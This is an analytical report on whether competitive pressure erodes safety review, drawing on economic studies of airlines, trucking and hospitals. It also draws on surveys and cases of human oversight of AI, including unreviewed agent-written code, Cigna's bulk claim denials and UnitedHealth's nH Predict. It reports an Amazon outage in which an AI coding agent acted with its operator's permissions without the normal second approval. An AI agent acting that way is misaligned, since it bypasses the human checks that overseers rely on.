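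Rose's data likewise show no rise in airline accidents after 1978. Sleiman (2021), in *Aviation Economics*, found that passengers in airline accidents between 1995 and 2018 suffered fewer injuries when the industry was less competitive. This is weaker evidence, because how badly an accident hurts people depends on much besides an airline's spending on safety.

The trucking record is less reassuring than it first appears, because safety enforcement increased along with competition. Many small firms with poor safety records entered the industry. Congress responded with safety laws in 1982, 1984 and 1986, which tightened vehicle standards and created a national system of driver's licences, and it paid for more inspections. Savage's result therefore provides little evidence of what competition would have done alone.

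According to Savage (1999), in *The Economics of Commercial Transportation Safety*, trucking killed about 4,900 people a year in the early 1990s, and 87% of them were pedestrians or people in other vehicles. Fatal truck crashes per mile fell by more than half over 20 years, but roads became safer for everyone during that period. Savage also found that crashes caused fewer than one in nine employee injuries in trucking and on the railways.

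### English hospitals

Hospitals in England have competed both with and without fixed prices. Before 2006, local public agencies bargained with hospitals over prices, and doctors referred patients to whichever hospital was available. A reform then fixed the price of each treatment and gave every patient a choice of five hospitals, according to NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*.

In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) compared hospitals that had others nearby with hospitals that had few potential rivals, before and after the reform. They used data from 162 hospitals, each of which discharged about 68,000 patients a year. They found that in areas with more potential for competition, the reform reduced deaths and shortened stays without raising costs. Propper and co-authors had earlier found, however, that death rates rose when hospitals competed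 on price.

### What separates harmful from harmless competition

| Setting | Price | What customers wanted and could see | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Fixed | Wanted a pass and could see the result | More cars passed that should have failed |
| Generic drugs | Set by firms | Wanted good quality but could not see it | More serious recalls |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Fixed | Wanted good care and could choose where to go | Fewer deaths |
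| English hospitals earlier | Negotiated | Local agencies bargained on patients' behalf | More deaths |
| Railways after 1980 | Largely set by firms | Freight customers could often judge quality | Fewer injuries as finances recovered |

Economic theory, as Ball and colleagues summarise it, predicts that competition improves quality when a regulator fixes prices, but may raise or lower quality when firms set their own. Neither the hospitals nor New York's garages could undercut their rivals, so they competed by giving customers more of what they wanted. The hospitals fit the prediction because patients wanted to survive, but the garages seem not to because drivers wanted their cars to pass inspection. When prices are fixed, competition therefore improves safety only if customers want the check to be strict.

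Customers also have to be able to recognise good quality. Savage points out that a company that ships freight every day is constantly settling small claims for loss and damage, and so learns which carriers are careful. Passengers travel too seldom to learn much. In a later chapter, Savage notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it is arguably the most important thing they sell.

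A firm's finances affect safety separately from the number of rivals it faces. Railways became safer after deregulation made them both more competitive and more profitable. Small airlines with thin margins had more accidents, and small factories facing Chinese imports had more injuries. These results suggest that competition harms safety in large part by bringing firms close to failure, so firms with healthy profits may be able to face a lot of competition without becoming careless.

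The effect of competition also depends on who pays the checker. Competition affected only the garages that had outside customers. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Becker and Milbourn of bond ratings, which the companies issuing the bonds pay for. Ratings rose when a third agency entered the market, although the bonds had not necessarily become safer. In both markets, customers who wanted a favourable result could switch to another checker.

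### How far the findings carry over to AI review

The emissions study applies best where a company uses AI to check people who want to pass. A bank that screens new customers for money laundering is in a similar position to a New York garage. Applicants want an account quickly and may go to another bank if a human reviewer delays them. Armour and colleagues' results suggest that a bank that accepts a launderer loses little beyond the fine, so competition should lead it to loosen review unless fines are large. The insurer's claims desk is different because the insurer pays for the bad claims it approves.

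Wrongly refused claims are more like faulty generic drugs, because customers can't see how carefully anyone reads their claims. But a regulator can inspect a drug factory, and a laboratory can test a suspect pill. By contrast, someone usually has to review a claim's whole file again to find out whether an AI system was wrong to refuse it. Competition could therefore plausibly do more damage here than it did in the drug industry.

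The hospital result is a more hopeful precedent, but it probably depends on outcomes that people can compare, and deaths are easy to count. Buyers of home insurance would need a similar measure, such as the share of each company's refusals that an independent body overturns. Even then, customers might choose the cheaper policy, because insurers set their own prices.

Of these findings, the one on financial distress applies most directly to companies that deploy AI, because McManus and Schaur's reasoning doesn't depend on what a firm makes. A start-up that sells AI-written legal letters and has six months of money left has little reason to pay a lawyer to check them for errors that will surface in two years. The start-up resembles the new garages, many of which closed before their reputations could matter. Established insurers and banks have more to lose, but there is less evidence about them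 because the studies by Chen and colleagues and by Caskey and Ozel excluded financial firms.

The effects in these studies are also modest compared with what people fear from AI. Suppose pressure increased the errors reaching the insurer's customers by 12%, the same proportion as the extra injuries in Caskey and Ozel's study. On the insurer's original figures, the share of claims still wrong after review would rise from 0.8% to about 0.9%, the same result as if review caught 55% of errors instead of 60%. Without any review, 2% of claims would be wrong.

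The small effects offer only limited reassurance about AI, because firms in these industries could rarely abandon a safety measure completely. An airline has to meet federal safety standards, and a garage has to run some kind of test before it passes a car. Where no such rule applies to an AI system, a company can quickly remove all its reviewers. The older studies give a fair idea of which firms will be tempted to cut review, but they may badly underestimate how much those firms will cut.

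Better technology can also hide the effect of competition. The risk of flying with a large American airline fell by more than 90% in the 35 years to the mid-1990s, so an airline could have neglected its maintenance somewhat and still had a better record than in the past. Rose dealt with this by comparing airlines within the same year. AI error rates can change much faster than airline risk did. If a new model halved the insurer's error rate to 1% while the catch rate slipped to 55%, the share of claims still wrong after review would fall from 0.8% to 0.45%. The insurer could truthfully report that its decisions were more accurate than ever, even though its reviewers were catching a smaller share of errors. To separate the effect of competition from that of better models, researchers would have to compare companies with many rivals to companies with few, all using the same model on similar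 cases in the same months.

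## What surveys show about human review in companies

Economists have studied competition using injury and accident figures that governments had already collected for decades. Few comparable records of human review exist yet, but many surveys in 2025 and 2026 asked managers how much their companies let AI do without a person, and some also asked about pressure to move quickly.

### VentureBeat's surveys from June to August 2026

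The technology news site VentureBeat came closest to asking whether companies are loosening human review. It asked respondents whether their companies already let automated tests alone approve some changes to production (the live systems that staff and customers use), or were building systems that would allow this within a year.

| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 157 | 108 | 140 |
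| Company allows unreviewed changes or is building towards them | 66% | 75% | 56% |
| Company expects to keep human approval | – | 20% | 42% |
| An AI feature passed its tests and then failed customers | 50% | 49% | 61% |

Startup Kit Arabic's *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reports the June results, and Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) reports some of the July results. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) compares July with August. The second and third rows cover only companies that deploy autonomous agents, although the June figure may include everyone surveyed. The August figure would be 47% if it included everyone surveyed.

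Of the companies with agents in August, 32% already exempted certain low-risk agents or changes from review, and another 24% were working towards this. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future had more than doubled in a month.

That is a very fast change for company policy, and part of it may be due to differences in who answered. VentureBeat surveyed separate, self-selected groups of its readers and panel members in July and August, rather than following the same companies. Even if both groups had been random samples of about 100 companies each, the true fall from 75% could have been between about 6 and 32 percentage points.

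People with the final say over buying AI made up 53% of the August respondents, compared with 44% in July, but this difference does not explain the fall. In July, 88% of these buyers were willing to do without human approval, a higher share than among other respondents. If views had not changed, the larger share of buyers would have raised the overall figure to about 77%. Instead, the figure among buyers fell to 61%. The July and August respondents could still have differed in other ways, such as industry or experience with agents.

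The budget answers also suggest a smaller change. When asked which kind of spending on reliability would grow most over the next year, 31% chose human review in July and 30% in August. We might expect that figure to rise if many companies had just decided to keep their reviewers. Meanwhile, use of OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% to 59%. Companies can use more automated tests and still want a person to make the final decision, and Plumb interprets the results this way.

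VentureBeat's question also covers only part of human review. For the home insurer, that part is whether someone must approve a software change before it goes live. The insurer could keep that approval but stop having people read individual claims, or it could let tests approve a new screen layout while a handler still reads every claim. Allowing low-risk changes without review may be sensible, so a "yes" does not show that a company has become careless.

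### Companies whose AI had already failed

In VentureBeat's July survey, 85% of companies whose AI had failed customers were moving to cut human review, according to Renascence. If firms learn from their mistakes, these companies should be the most reluctant to do so. The share of all respondents who trusted automated testing rose from 5% in June to 13% in July, but VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* attributes most of that increase to companies that had not yet had a failure.

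This could be evidence for the competition argument, because the companies seem to be giving up review even though they know the tests are unreliable, but it could also result from how many agents they use. Companies that use many agents have more chances to see one fail and more to gain from automating approval. If each agent has a 2% chance of failing customers in a given year, a company with five agents has about a 10% chance of at least one failure, while a company with 50 has about a 64% chance. The company with 50 agents might be automating its approvals because it has so many agents to manage, whatever its rivals are doing.

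The group is also small. About half of the 108 people surveyed in July reported a failure, so the 85% is a share of at most about 53 companies. In August, reported failures were higher and support for dropping approval was lower. Companies learning from failure could explain this, but VentureBeat surveyed different people in August, and the August failure figure covers only companies that test their AI before release.

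In VentureBeat's October survey, 47% of respondents' companies had replaced the AI model inside a working application in the past year (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% found it almost effortless. When a change takes a month to prepare, waiting a day for someone to approve it adds little to the delay. Pressure to keep up with competitors therefore gives a company less reason to drop this kind of approval than to drop the review of individual customers' cases.

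### How much companies let AI do alone

Surveys on trust in AI agents suggest that companies are very cautious. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025. Only 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own, 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised uses or work outside the core of the business (Lichtenberg, 2025, *HBR*). Workato and Amazon Web Services, which sell automation and computing services, sponsored the research.

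Surveys of what AI systems already do give different results. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* that more than half said their teams' AI could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. The figure was 59% for chatbots and virtual agents and 54% for tools that write text or code.

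Both results can be true, because a bank might let software block suspicious card payments without human review and still refuse to let an agent approve mortgages. Its manager would report unreviewed AI in one survey and a lack of full trust in the other. The two articles also appeared about eleven months apart, and agents improved a great deal in between.

Companies also differ in where they require human involvement. In KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026), a survey of 130 leaders of American organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 60% did not let agents use sensitive data without human oversight, but fewer than half kept a person involved across high-risk work. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering staff and found that about a quarter never let agents write new code. Respondents were much more willing to let agents look for the cause of a fault. Pogorelec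 (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, attributes this to how long mistakes take to reverse, since a badly set alarm takes a minute to fix and faulty code in a live system can take much longer.

Two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, asked 118 financial firms, including 19 insurers, to classify each of their uses of AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions itself but was designed to have humans oversee critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

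Firms rated 62% of their AI uses as having low "materiality", a measure of how much a use matters to the business, and 16% as high. High ratings were most common in general insurance, retail banking, and risk and compliance. The home insurer, as a general insurer, therefore works in one of the areas where removing a reviewer could harm a firm most.

However, a count of uses can hide many unreviewed decisions. A fraud filter that screens a million payments counts the same as a tool that summarises three contracts. A design that calls for human oversight also doesn't guarantee that the person has time to provide it. The survey is two years old and predates most of the recent growth in agents. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* mentions a new survey by the two regulators, which would show whether the 2% has grown.

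### Whether people are checking more or less

Some surveys suggest that human checking has increased. In a survey by the employment company Globalization Partners, most workers reported spending more time checking and correcting work done with AI, and few reported spending less. Help Net Security's *The AI oversight paradox* reports that companies were adding oversight because few executives trusted the results. Only 23% had total confidence in the accuracy of AI output. Engineers in the Splunk survey call the time they spend double-checking an agent's reasoning the "verification tax".

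Companies can spend more total time checking AI output while checking each result less closely. Suppose an insurer's AI drafts ten times as many letters and its staff spend twice as long checking them. Each letter then gets a fifth of the checking time it used to get. The staff could truthfully report spending more time on review, even though the review has become less thorough.

Some employees also appear to skip checks that their employers expect. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 45% of decision-makers believed their people used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable, and 37% said AI had made it unclear who was responsible for a decision. In the Splunk survey, 56% of companies had no way to measure the quality of their agents' output, so they could not estimate *p*, the error rate, and had little basis for deciding how much review was worthwhile.

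Companies often react when AI fails visibly. The communications company Sinch surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries, and 74% said their companies had shut down a customer-facing agent or rolled it back after launch. The usual cause was exposure of customer data, according to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. The figure was 81% among companies with the most developed AI governance, perhaps because they were better at noticing failures or used more agents. These results support the view that firms act in their own interest to control AI, at least when someone notices the problem. The survey doesn't show how many companies brought back human review, since a company can also fix the agent or replace it with a web form.

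### Whether companies blame competition

Managers often report pressure to move quickly. In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey*, 45% of respondents said prioritizing speed to market was holding back AI governance. Fewer blamed a lack of money (34%) or knowledge (33%). Among technical leaders, who are closest to delivery deadlines, 56% blamed the priority on speed.

Small and large companies both felt this pressure. The figure was 54% at companies with up to 500 employees and 49% at those with more than 5,000, so companies in between must have been well below both. If the pressure came mainly from tight budgets, it should fall steadily as companies get bigger. Small companies did complain more of tight budgets, but so did medium-sized ones.

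The results are weaker evidence about human review than they seem. Governance in this survey includes written policies, staff training and plans for handling incidents, and a company could neglect all of these and still have a person check every decision. The desire for speed may not come from competition, because a monopolist also earns money sooner by launching sooner. Only 31% of respondents' organisations deployed AI without developing it, while 21% developed it without deploying it and most of the rest did both.

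A survey for the security company TrendAI addresses competition more directly. Across 23 countries, 67% of decision-makers had felt pressured to approve AI projects despite security concerns, according to Shadow AI Watch. One in seven called their concerns "extreme" but approved the project anyway, to keep up with competitors or with demand inside the company. The answer combines these two reasons, so it can't show how many would have refused without competition.

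The Vanson Bourne survey also found that 87% of decision-makers thought AI projects needed faster authorisation "to stay competitive". Pogorelec points out that 91% of the same people thought their company's approval and control of AI needed to be more effective. They may have wanted a shorter process that caught more problems, which is possible if the current one is mostly waiting for committees to meet. Forty-five percent put strong governance and responsible use among their highest priorities, compared with 26% for deploying AI as fast as possible.

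All three surveys are mainly about how AI projects are approved or governed, which is different from reviewing what a system does once it is running. The home insurer's managers might rush to buy a claims system because a rival has one, then have a handler check every claim for years, or they might spend a year examining the system and end those checks the day it starts. Competitive pressure could affect approval and review quite differently, because approval delays a project once, while checking each claim costs money for as long as the system runs.

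Other surveys show pressure to adopt AI. The Executive Magazine's *Insight to Impact* reports that 85% of decision-makers worried about being left behind if they moved too slowly. In the Globalization Partners survey, 62% of business leaders felt pressure from their own organisations to use AI, although only 38% found it personally beneficial. A firm under this kind of pressure may buy AI it doesn't need, but it has no particular reason to stop checking the AI's output.

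Asking managers why they cut human review can miss the effect of competition. In Hendrycks's selection argument, review can disappear without anyone deciding to cut it because of a rival. A manager who removed a reviewer to meet a cost target would report the target, and might not know that the company set it after losing customers. Managers may also blame competitors when competition was not the reason, because it is a convenient excuse.

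### Plans, sponsors and the meaning of oversight

For *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), Deloitte surveyed 501 American managers and executives whose organisations were at least trying out agents. Of these, 61% expected most of their agents to be "generally autonomous" within four years, with people overseeing them. Yet 70% did not feel they could trust and govern agents, and 75% thought people working with agents created more value than agents working alone. In Deloitte's global survey, 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, but 21% reported a mature way of governing them. These companies could miss their targets, improve their controls in time, or deploy agents without adequate controls.

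Respondents also seem to call systems "autonomous" even when they require a good deal of human approval. *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) reports that in a survey by Riverbed, which sells network-monitoring software, 90% planned to pursue autonomous IT and 77% required human approval. If both percentages cover the same people, at least two-thirds gave both answers.

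"Human in the loop", the usual term for keeping a person involved, doesn't specify how much that person checks. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes engineers at the power company Duke Energy who review the results of simulations coordinated by agents and then make the decisions. At DBS Bank, chains of 70 to 80 agents help prepare credit memos, and people are responsible for the final analysis. Both companies could truthfully say in a survey that they have a human in the loop. But a banker who reads a finished memo may have no practical way to check what each agent contributed, and the bank could give the same survey answer if the banker signed the memo without reading it.

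Respondents' definitions can change between surveys. The share of KPMG's respondents who had deployed agents fell from 42% to 26% in one quarter. KPMG thinks the lower figure understates what leading companies are doing, partly because those companies had adopted a stricter definition of an agent. If people's definition of "human approval" changed in a similar way, reported rates of review could rise or fall even though companies had changed nothing.

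Many of the sponsors sell products, and the findings tend to suit those products. Zapier's *The Ultimate Enterprise AI Governance Report*, from a company that sells automation software, describes manual reviews as unable to keep pace with AI. Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI in 2026*, from a company that sells monitoring software, calls human oversight "intentional and enduring". Pacific AI, which sponsored the Gradient Flow survey, sells AI governance tools. Sponsorship influences which questions people are asked and which answers appear in the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false.

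A sponsored survey can still reach the right conclusion. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey of regulators, financial firms and technology vendors that also concluded that traditional manual oversight is poorly suited to AI. It warned that errors become harder to detect as decisions become more automated.

Some of the reports contain inconsistencies. Gradient Flow gives the share of small companies that monitor their working AI systems as 9% in its main findings and 29% in its conclusion. KPMG describes a survey of 130 leaders but publishes tables with 305 responses. These inconsistencies don't affect the main results much, but they are a reason not to read anything into differences of a few points.

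### A survey that could settle the question

None of these surveys compares companies that face strong competition with similar companies that face little. To do that, a survey would have to use a measure of human review that is comparable across companies, and follow the same companies over time.

A survey could start by asking each company to choose the AI system that made or proposed the most decisions affecting customers in the previous month. The main question would be how many out of every 100 of these decisions a person examined before they took effect. The survey would also ask how many minutes each examination took, how many decisions the reviewer changed, and whether the reviewer could change them without a manager's permission. These questions would identify review that exists in name only much better than asking whether a human is in the loop.

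The survey would repeat these questions every six months. Companies that had reduced review would also select what had changed first from a list of options such as a faster rival, a cheaper rival, an internal cost target, fewer AI errors, reviewers who caught little, or a new automated check. These answers would help interpret the results, but competition should be measured with data from outside the company, such as prices or the number of rivals in its market.

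Researchers would then need competition to increase in some places and not in others. If a large insurer began to settle claims instantly in ten American states, for example, researchers could compare other insurers' human review in those states with their review in the remaining states, before and after the change. If review fell by the same amount everywhere, better AI or lower budgets would be a more likely cause than the added competition. Insurers that set one policy for the whole country would make a difference between states harder to detect, so the survey would have to ask about each state separately.

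To find out whether the lost review mattered, some of the companies would also have to plant errors or recheck a random sample of decisions, as in the insurer's audit. If review fell sharply in the competitive states but the number of errors reaching customers stayed the same, the competition argument would be right that firms cut review but wrong that the cuts cause harm.

The sample would have to be much larger than VentureBeat's. If 20% of companies without new competition cut review, compared with 30% of those facing it, researchers would need about 300 companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The US Census Bureau already surveys far more businesses than that, but few answered its extra questions on AI, and companies that had quietly stopped checking might be the least willing to reply. A financial regulator could probably get more complete answers and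 could compare some of them with the companies' claims files.

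## What happened at companies that changed their review

Managers who answer surveys may not know how much checking their staff do. Software projects, court cases and press investigations provide more direct evidence, although most of it concerns organisations that work in public or got into trouble.

### Code written by agents

Programmers usually propose a change to shared software as a pull request, which others can read and comment on before someone merges it into the project. GitHub, a website that hosts many public projects, records the discussion, so researchers can count how often a person commented on a change that an AI agent wrote.

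Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular public code repositories. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and another 22.7% had recorded reviews only from AI agents. A person visibly took part in only about one in six.

The low figure is mostly not a reaction to AI. In repositories where Duma and colleagues could compare agents' pull requests with those written by people, humans took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the others. Many public projects have little recorded human review. A maintainer can also read a change and merge it without commenting, which the study counts as no review.

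People did comment differently on the agents' work, though. About a quarter of their comments on it were commands to an agent, such as an instruction to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% of their comments on other people's work. Someone can give such a command without reading the code closely.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that human review of agents' code had become much more common. They collected the full history of 2,860 public repositories up to February 2026. In May 2025, 34% of the repositories with agent-written changes merged all of those changes without human review. By February 2026, 13% did. Over the same period, the share of merged agent-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over half to about 12%, slightly below the rate for human-written changes.

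Projects that skipped some reviews also seem to have chosen which ones to skip. The agents' changes to tests went without human review 69% of the time, compared with 41% for their reorganisations of existing code and 25% for their bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that projects review the changes they consider riskier. For human-written code, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%.

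### Why the two studies differ

The studies cover different periods. Duma and colleagues used a collection called AIDev. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) reports that the merged agent changes in AIDev's popular repositories date from December 2024 to July 2025. Most of that period was before the decline that Agarwal and colleagues observed, or early in it. Duma and colleagues also did not limit their count to merged changes, so it could include proposals that needed no review because everyone ignored them.

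Part of the fall from 34% to 13% may have come from projects using agents more, which would shrink the "reviewed nothing" group even if review habits stayed the same. Suppose each agent-written change has a 50% chance of going unreviewed. A repository that merges one such change in a month has a 50% chance of having reviewed none, but a repository that merges three has only a 12.5% chance. Greater use of agents can't explain the whole fall, because the share of individual changes that went unreviewed also dropped.

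The improvement also depends on who counts as a reviewer. On average, the person who had set the agent to work was the only person to take part in reviewing 40.1% of a project's agent-written changes. A second person looked at about 25% of the agents' changes, compared with 48% of the human-written ones. The operator's review counts as human review because the operator can correct the agent's work, but the operator also chose the task and may have misunderstood it in the same way as the agent. Agents' code now gets more human review than it did in early 2025, but that review is less independent than the checks programmers make on each other's work.

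### How closely people read the code

People can review every change to a project and still read each one less carefully. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for this in the public AI projects of 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use, both in early 2024 and from late 2025 to June 2026. The rate for changes with detected AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

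By June 2026, reviewers were writing 46% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on changes without detected AI use, and 36% as many on changes with it. Meanwhile, regular contributors were submitting a median of 183% more code. Reviewers may therefore have been writing more comments in total while giving each line less than half as much attention.

Fewer comments do not always mean less care. Automated checks may now catch the small mistakes that people used to point out, and some AI-written code is long but simple. The evidence is stronger for accounts that submit hundreds of changes a quarter through automation. Bodkin and colleagues found that people reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but less than 30% by 2026. (Among repositories active throughout, the rate fell only to about 40%.)

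The effect on errors is harder to establish. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 3.7% of merged agent-written changes needed a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of human-written ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent-written changes. About half of the fixes came in the first week.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that projects completely undid 6.1% of changes by OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% by an agent called Devin, and 11.5% by people. But Codex had the highest rate of follow-up fixes among the five agents that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied, so code that rarely needs undoing may still often need repair. A single error rate for "AI code" would therefore be a poor guide for a firm deciding how much to review. Neither study compares reviewed changes with similar unreviewed ones, so they can't show how many errors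 human review prevented.

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI reviewers in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*. Projects merged 68.4% of the changes that only people had commented on, but 45.2% of the changes that only AI reviewers had commented on. They conclude that AI reviewers should assist people instead of replacing them. But some changes may get no human comments because nobody wants them, and those would be less likely to be merged however good the AI reviewer was.

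### Public projects compared with companies

A company pays both the programmer who proposes a change and the colleague who reviews it, but in a public project a stranger can generate a change in minutes that takes volunteers an hour to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. They were willing to review AI-written work if the contributor had explained and tested it and would take responsibility for it afterwards. Some projects require this. The paper cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 leading repositories, and 74% of those 118 required human involvement.

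Companies can require review more easily than public projects can, since they can stop employees from merging code alone. They may also discuss a change in a meeting that leaves no record on GitHub. But they have deadlines and customers, which many public projects lack.

These records therefore can't show whether competition reduces review, but they do show that people sometimes skip it without much competitive pressure. Many public projects have no paying customers to lose, yet in mid-2025 over half of the agents' merged changes in the sample had no human review. People may have skipped review because they were unfamiliar with the tools, which would also explain why review increased as projects gained experience.

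### Amazon's two sets of outages

Amazon has confirmed that it added a review requirement after an incident involving an AI tool. In December 2025, a fault interrupted a service that customers of its cloud-computing business, AWS, use to track their costs. According to the Financial Times, engineers had let an AI coding agent resolve a problem without intervening. According to The Decoder's account of the story, the agent had the same permissions as its operator, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that would normally be required.

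Amazon blames a misconfigured access role, not AI, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. It describes the interruption as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions. But in the same statement it says that it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. (The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer.)

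Both accounts may be largely right. Access settings determine when an engineer has to ask a colleague, so a mistake in those settings can remove human review without anyone deciding to drop it. An agent that inherits its operator's permissions also inherits any such mistake and can act on it faster than a person would.

Reports of a second rule are less reliable. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. The Decoder, again drawing on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer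 followed bad advice an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal page.

Roytburg reports that, in an internal memo obtained by CNBC, Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that lists new uses of AI, without fully established safeguards, among the contributing factors. One can reasonably conclude that Amazon became more cautious about such changes, but not that the senior-approval rule exists.

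None of these documents shows that Amazon loosened review to save money or keep up with competitors. The company cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, and several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more incidents to handle. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages, according to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Amazon managers also wanted 80% of staff to use its coding agent every week, according to a news report reposted by ThreatCluster. The job cuts and the usage target could both lead engineers to check less, but this is an inference.

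### Cigna's bulk denials

The best-known case of nominal review in health insurance involves software that was probably much simpler than today's AI. In 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong described the American insurer Cigna's PXDX ("procedure to diagnosis") system in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*.

A doctor's office sends Cigna a claim with one code for the test or treatment and another for the patient's diagnosis. The software checks whether the diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers that test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the software puts the claim in a batch for denial. Former employees say a Cigna doctor then signs off on the whole batch without opening the patients' files.

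Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Reading each file for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours and cost $3.75 million at an assumed wage of $150 an hour. The doctors could overturn a denial, but they could not have judged in 1.2 seconds whether it was right.

The investigation also documented a financial motive. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, its staff estimated that the company would save about $2.4 million a year and that only 5% of patients would appeal. A former executive who helped create PXDX said his group had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, a competitor. His account shows how a cheaper practice can spread between firms, but not that Cigna adopted it because of competition.

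Cigna says PXDX is simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also says the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't prevent anyone from receiving care. Patients may still be billed for that care if Cigna denies the claim.

Patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue. The judge found it plausible that Cigna had broken its own plan terms, which call for a medical director to decide whether care is necessary, but did not decide whether the patients' allegations were true.

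### UnitedHealth's predicted discharge dates

UnitedHealth's nH Predict came from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It is used for older patients who go to a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after a hospital stay. Many have Medicare Advantage plans, in which the US government pays a private insurer to cover their care.

Staff enter details such as the patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities. The algorithm compares these with records of about six million earlier patients to predict how long the patient will need care. A case manager then follows the patient's progress against the predicted date. If the company decides that the patient no longer qualifies, one of its doctors signs the denial and payment stops, unless the patient appeals successfully.

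Ross and Herman, reporters at the medical news site STAT, wrote in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the prediction, and later within 1%. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Former employees said they risked discipline if they strayed from the target. No figure comparable to Cigna's 1.2 seconds is available for UnitedHealth's doctors. The reported problem was that case managers who knew the patient had little authority to disagree with the predicted date.

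UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a guide to the care a patient may need. It says that the tool does not make coverage decisions, and that the company's doctors make them according to government criteria and the terms of the plan. Those statements could be accurate even if a target discouraged staff from departing from the prediction.

A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 alleges that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is not the algorithm's error rate, although the complaint treats it as such. The appeal rate looks low compared with the figure for all Medicare Advantage insurers. In 2023, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of denied requests for advance approval, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly, according to KFF, a health-policy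 research organisation.

Insurers had to reverse fewer than one in ten of their denials, even by KFF's figures. If half of all denials were wrong, an insurer would still avoid paying for most of the wrong ones. It may lose some customers, but *s*, its share of the loss, would be low for patients who never appeal.

A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare had denied 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The insurer's use of automation was growing during that period, but the figures don't show how many denials nH Predict influenced. UnitedHealth's motive for the reported targets is inferred from how it is paid. Medicare Advantage insurers receive a fixed payment for each member, so shorter stays save them money.

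In February 2025, the judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth. The remaining two are that the company broke its contractual promise to have doctors and other clinical staff make the decisions, and that it acted in bad faith. As in the Cigna case, the ruling left the facts to be decided later.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank of Australia replaced customer-service staff. These staff could correct bad automated answers, although they were not strictly reviewers. Customers who could not reach a person lost that safeguard.

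In early 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna introduced an AI assistant built with OpenAI. Klarna said that in its first month the assistant handled two-thirds of customer-service chats, equal to the work of 700 full-time agents, and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. The company expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit.

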